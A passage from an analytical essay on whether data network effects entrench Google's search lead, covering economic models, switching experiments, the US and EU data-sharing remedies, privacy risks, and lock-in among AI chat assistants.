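Users then respond to the difference. Let s measure how strongly they respond, so that a 1% gap in error changes the ratio of users by about s per cent. Let A be the ratio the leader would have if both products were equally good, because of habit, reputation or default settings. The ratio in the next period is

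r′ = A × r^(c × s)

Suppose A is 1 and the leader's only advantage is a head start of 1.1 users to 1. The market then tips only if c × s is greater than 1. If c is 0.3 and s is 4, c × s is 1.2 and the lead grows every period. After 20 periods the leader has about 39 users for each of the rival's, or 97% of the market. If c is 0.05 and s is still 4, c × s is 0.2, and the ratio falls to 1.02 after one period and soon to almost exactly 1.

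Below that threshold, the loop still magnifies the leader's other advantages. The ratio settles at A^(1 / (1 − c × s)), so a leader that would have three users for each of its rival's through habit alone ends up with nine if c × s is 0.5. The same formula can be used to estimate roughly what sharing data could achieve. The table shows the effect of giving the rival equally good data, assuming that Google's nine-to-one lead is stable and that s is 2.

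| Exponent c | Rival's error with a ninth of the data | Value of s above which the market tips | Leader's share after the rival gets equal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 12% higher | 20 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 25% higher | 10 | 85% |
| 0.3 | 93% higher | 3.3 | 71% |

When people compare results and move to the better engine, s is large, which strengthens the loop but also lets a newcomer with a better product win them over. If people never compare, s is close to zero, and the leader keeps its users through habit whether or not it has better data. Giving its rivals data would then change very little.

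The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright, who study the same loop, are less inclined to expect tipping. In *Data-enabled learning*, they argue that data network effects are usually weaker than ordinary network effects. A telephone is useless if nobody else has one, but the first person to use a new search engine still gets results. In *Is knowledge power?* (2021), they set out the factors that decide whether an advantage from data lasts, such as how soon extra data stops helping and whether rivals can get similar data elsewhere.

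These tests give mixed results for web search. Old clicks lose value as the web changes, so a newcomer does not have to match twenty years of records. But rivals cannot buy a comparable record of rare queries, and extra data keeps helping with those queries for a long time.

*Data‐enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) models learning across users separately from learning within one user's history. A click on a buckwheat recipe improves the results for other users, and this kind of learning can tip a market toward one company. If Google remembers that one man avoids wheat, only his own results improve, but he has a reason to stay because a rival would have to learn about him from the beginning.

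### Rare queries, common queries and paid trials of Bing

For *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (2022), Tobias Klein, Madina Kurmangaliyeva, Jens Prüfer and Patricia Prüfer worked with a small search engine to compare its results with those of larger ones. The small engine could match Google's quality on popular queries when neither personalised its results, and the overall gap came from less popular queries. An experiment that kept the small engine's algorithm fixed and varied only the amount of data it could use confirmed this. In terms of the power law, popular queries have reached the flat part of the curve, while rare ones are still on the steep part.

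In *Search Engines and Data Retention* (2017), Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker studied what happened when search engines began keeping identifiable search records for less time. They found little evidence that accuracy suffered, judging by whether people had to repeat their searches. This suggests that old records of individual users add little to accuracy, but it does not show how well an engine would do if it had never received most rare queries.

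Better algorithms can also replace some of the data. Mehta's later ruling on remedies, *Memorandum Opinion* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025), describes a newer Google ranking model, RankEmbed BERT. Google trained it on a hundredth of the data used for earlier ranking models, and it gave better results. Its language ability lets it handle rare queries by relating them to similar ones. A rival with a strong language model could presumably do some of the same, although Google still trained RankEmbed BERT on its users' searches and its raters' scores.

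Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence on switching in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, a field experiment with American desktop users. They recruited more than 2,000 people and followed their searches for two weeks (Tech Brew, 2025). They made some Google users choose a search engine, paid others to use Bing for two weeks, and changed the default from Google to Bing for another group.

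The active choice raised Bing's share by only 1.1 percentage points, evidently because people already believed that Google was better. Payment had a larger effect. The Google users who accepted money to try Bing came to rate its quality higher on average, and 33% of them wanted to keep using it after the payments ended. Many users whose default had changed did not switch back, which Allcott and colleagues attribute to inattention. In the 2026 version of the paper, they estimate that removing all these user-side obstacles would double Bing's market share.

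They also estimated that Google's click and query data would improve Bing's results somewhat but have a limited effect on Bing's market share. This fits the model at a low value of c × s, where most of the lead comes from habit and belief. The experiment covered only desktop computers, where Bing is strongest, so it may understate how much data would help a rival on phones. People who accept money to try another search engine may also be more open to it than those who refuse.

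Together, these findings suggest that data explains part of Google's lead, mainly through rare queries, and that users' reluctance to try anything else explains at least as much. Mehta's findings support this. Bing handled about 80% of searches on Microsoft's Edge browser, where it is the default. Some Edge users must have chosen the browser because they like Microsoft's products, but Bing's share elsewhere was so small that the default must account for much of the difference.

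### The American remedy

In September 2025 Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He banned exclusive contracts but let Google keep paying for default positions. He also ordered it to share some of its search index (the catalogue of web pages it has collected) and some of its data on how users interact with results, including data behind Navboost and RankEmbed. Only "qualified competitors" can receive the data, and Google does not have to share its advertising data. Mehta kept the order narrower than the government wanted, partly because he thought rivals with too much of Google's data could copy its results instead of building their own search engines.

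By April 2025, chatbots had changed the case. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, testified that month that OpenAI had asked Google for access to its search technology and been refused, and that ChatGPT was years away from its goal of answering 80% of queries with its own search technology. OpenAI already had hundreds of millions of users, but it had not been able to use their chats to build a search engine that worked without relying on Google's or Microsoft's.

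Both sides have appealed. The government wants the appeals court to reverse the decision that lets Google share advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google argues that it won by competing on merit and wants the court to overturn the monopoly finding, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). They jointly asked for oral arguments as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

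Google and the government are also still arguing in Mehta's court over how to carry out his order. Google says the government's proposed measures go beyond what he intended, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. So two years after the monopoly ruling, it is too early to tell whether shared data has helped any American rival.

### The European order

Article 6(11) of the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), a law for the largest online platforms, obliges Google to give rival search engines its ranking, query, click and view data on fair terms, after making the searchers anonymous. The obligation took effect in March 2024, and the EU did not have to prove that Google had broken competition law to impose it.

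Google's first offer of search data attracted few buyers. Rijo (2026), in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*, reports that Google included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. The data was on average 4.5 months old when a buyer received it. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, which explains the order that followed, reports that Google's method removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries. Rivals could therefore buy plenty of data about popular queries, for which a small search engine can already match Google, but almost none about rare ones.

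On 16 July 2026 the Commission specified that Google must instead share the same kinds of data it uses to improve its own search engine, with a delay of at least seven days. Each recipient can have access for up to five years, at a price based on what the sharing costs Google.

The Commission also replaced Google's privacy method. Google must remove usernames, IP addresses and exact times, so that recipients cannot easily connect two searches by one person. It must drop very long queries and those with rare terms, such as full names, passwords and street addresses. It must also make the location and other details vague enough that each searcher is in a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language. The Commission says 95% of searchers will be in groups of at least 29,000.

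Google's rule depended on how many people had typed the same query, while the new one depends on how many people resemble the searcher. If only four people in the world had ever typed "buckwheat pancakes without egg for camping stove", Google's rule would have excluded the query and every click that followed it. The new rule can keep the query because its words are all common and thousands of other people in the same area use the same kind of phone and the same language.

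Chatbots that offer search functions qualify for the data, although Google had tried to exclude them. A company must either have provided a search service in the EU for at least two years, or be less than two years old and have raised more than €50 million. Its search service also needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU, and the company must pass an independent audit before it gets the data and every year afterwards.

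A chatbot company is allowed to use the data to understand queries and find the right web pages, but not to train general-purpose AI models. OpenAI could therefore use it to improve the search tool that fetches pages for ChatGPT, but not to train the model that writes the answers. The distinction is clear in principle, but an auditor may find it hard to check, since a chatbot may use the same model to turn the user's question into a search and to write the reply.

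The privacy-focused search engine DuckDuckGo has complained that rivals are audited to prove they handle the data properly, while nobody outside Google audits the cost and filter figures it reports (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*). The complaint is reasonable, because Google can make the data expensive or less useful by overstating its costs or filtering too much. The Commission reviews Google's cost estimates and filters, but it has to work from what Google submits.

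Google must start sharing in January 2027. On 29 September 2026 it challenged the order at the EU's General Court and asked the judges to suspend it while the case is pending, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026).

### Sharing searches without asking the searchers

Google's main objection concerns consent. AP's *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android* (2026) quotes Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, as saying that Europeans' searches would go to unfamiliar companies "without user knowledge or consent". The objection has some force, because people type things into a search box that they would not tell a friend, and someone who used Google in 2026 did not choose to help a start-up they had never heard of.

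The law does not require her consent, because complying with a legal obligation is another of the GDPR's six grounds for processing personal data. The DMA instead protects her by requiring anonymity, so her protection depends on whether the data can be traced back to her. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with numbers in place of names. Reporters from the *New York Times* identified one user, Thelma Arnold, by reading all the searches under her number.

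Google calls the European data "people's private search history" in a statement quoted in *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* (Schwartz, 2026). That is misleading, because the order requires Google to remove the links between a person's queries that made it possible to identify Arnold. Recipients get separate queries rather than anyone's history, but a single query can still reveal who typed it. The order therefore also requires Google to remove rare terms and forbids recipients to link the data with other records.

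Google's 30-user rule protected searchers well but removed most of what competitors needed, so its interest in privacy coincides with its interest in keeping rivals weak. The Commission, however, wants competition to succeed and may be tempted to accept more risk than searchers would. Talus (2026), writing as chair of the European Data Protection Board, welcomed the Commission's technical measures but declined to endorse the proposal as a whole. She warned that the method might not be enough to make data anonymous in other circumstances, and that giving chatbot companies access affects both how companies might reuse the data and how they might re-identify people. A chatbot company already stores long personal conversations and could match an unusual search to one of them.

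Anonymity under the DMA covers only the person who searches. Talus points out that the GDPR still applies to anyone named in a query, so each recipient becomes responsible for data about people who never used its product. If Ana's sister searches for Ana's full name and "coeliac", the filter for rare terms should remove the query. But a well-known person's name is not rare, and the Commission gives the footballer Kylian Mbappé as an example of a name that stays in the data. A search about his health would stay too, and like other bystanders, he has no setting to prevent this.

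Asking Google's users for consent before sharing their data with rivals could remove most of the benefit of sharing. If all the rivals are treated as one company, they have one unit of data to Google's nine. If Google shared everything, they would have ten units and, with c at 0.3, their error would fall by about 50%. If only 7% of Google's users agreed to share, which is the share of German Meta users who wanted the company to use their data for AI, the rivals would have 1.63 units and their error would fall by about 14%. If Google shared by default and one user in ten opted out, the error would still fall by about 48%.

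Giving people an easy way to refuse the sharing would therefore do very little harm to competition, even though the sharing does not rest on consent. It would also answer part of Google's objection, but most people would never hear of the option, as with Meta's objection form.

### Whether chat assistants are locking in

The Commission says it wants to stop Google's advantage in search from extending to its AI chatbots. Prüfer and Schottmüller describe this kind of spread into a neighbouring market. Chat assistants might also develop a data network effect, since ChatGPT has far more users than most of its rivals.

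So far the general ability of AI models has not followed their number of users. Before August 2025, Anthropic trained on consumers' chats only if they opted in, and its models still competed with the best in the world. The Chinese company DeepSeek had few users outside China when it released its R1 model in January 2025, but R1 came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model of the time. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. The leading open-weight models in late 2026 are Chinese and still only months behind.

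Chinese developers have users at home, and American companies accuse some of them of training on American models' answers. If the accusations are true, some of the Chinese developers' progress depends on the American companies' work. That would still weaken the case for lock-in, because one of Hagiu and Wright's tests is whether rivals can imitate what a company has learned from its customers. Anyone with an account can collect a chatbot's answers, whereas a search engine's click records stay on its servers.

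The mix of training data also explains the difference from search. Suppose two companies each have 100 units of web text and other general data, and the first adds nine units of user chats while the second adds one, for totals of 109 and 101. With an exponent of 0.1, the second company's error on general tasks is less than 1% higher. On a task that only user data covers, the first company has nine times as much relevant data, and the second company's error is 25% higher. Chats are too small a part of the training data to greatly affect how well a model does mathematics, but they may determine how well it handles a job that nobody describes on the web.

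Evidence from products is consistent with this. Training on real use improved Cursor's suggestions, Gboard's typing models and most versions of Meta's AI characters. SpaceXAI used Cursor's data for Grok 4.5 even though it already had a general chatbot. In all these cases, the model learned how people work with a particular tool, which is hard to learn from public text.

Even for products, the company with the most users does not always win. In 2024 and 2025 many programmers chose Anthropic's Claude models inside Cursor, although Anthropic did not by default train on code it received through business customers such as Cursor. Anthropic could train on public code and on practice tasks with tests that show whether a program works. Usage data probably matters most where no such test exists and only the user can judge the result, as with the timing of a suggestion or the tone of a character.

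Switching also differs between consumers and businesses. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns part of Anthropic, estimated in July 2025 that OpenAI's share of businesses' use of language models fell from 50% in 2023 to 25%, while Anthropic's rose to 32%. The firm has an interest in the result, but the change is large. Companies that build on these models test several and can often switch by changing a few lines of code. Among consumers, ChatGPT kept its lead after rivals caught up in quality. In terms of the model, businesses have a high s, while consumers stay mainly because of A, the habit and reputation that owe little to training data.

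Memory could make the consumer lead more durable. An assistant that remembers a user's diet, job and family is more useful to that user than an equally capable rival without that information, and the advantage grows with every conversation. This is the learning within one user's history that Hagiu and Wright describe, and sharing anonymous data among companies would not reduce the advantage. Letting users take their own records with them would help. In many cases, Article 20 of the GDPR already gives people the right to a copy of data they have provided, in a form that another service can read. It is unclear whether that right covers the notes an assistant has written about someone, which may be what a rival needs most.
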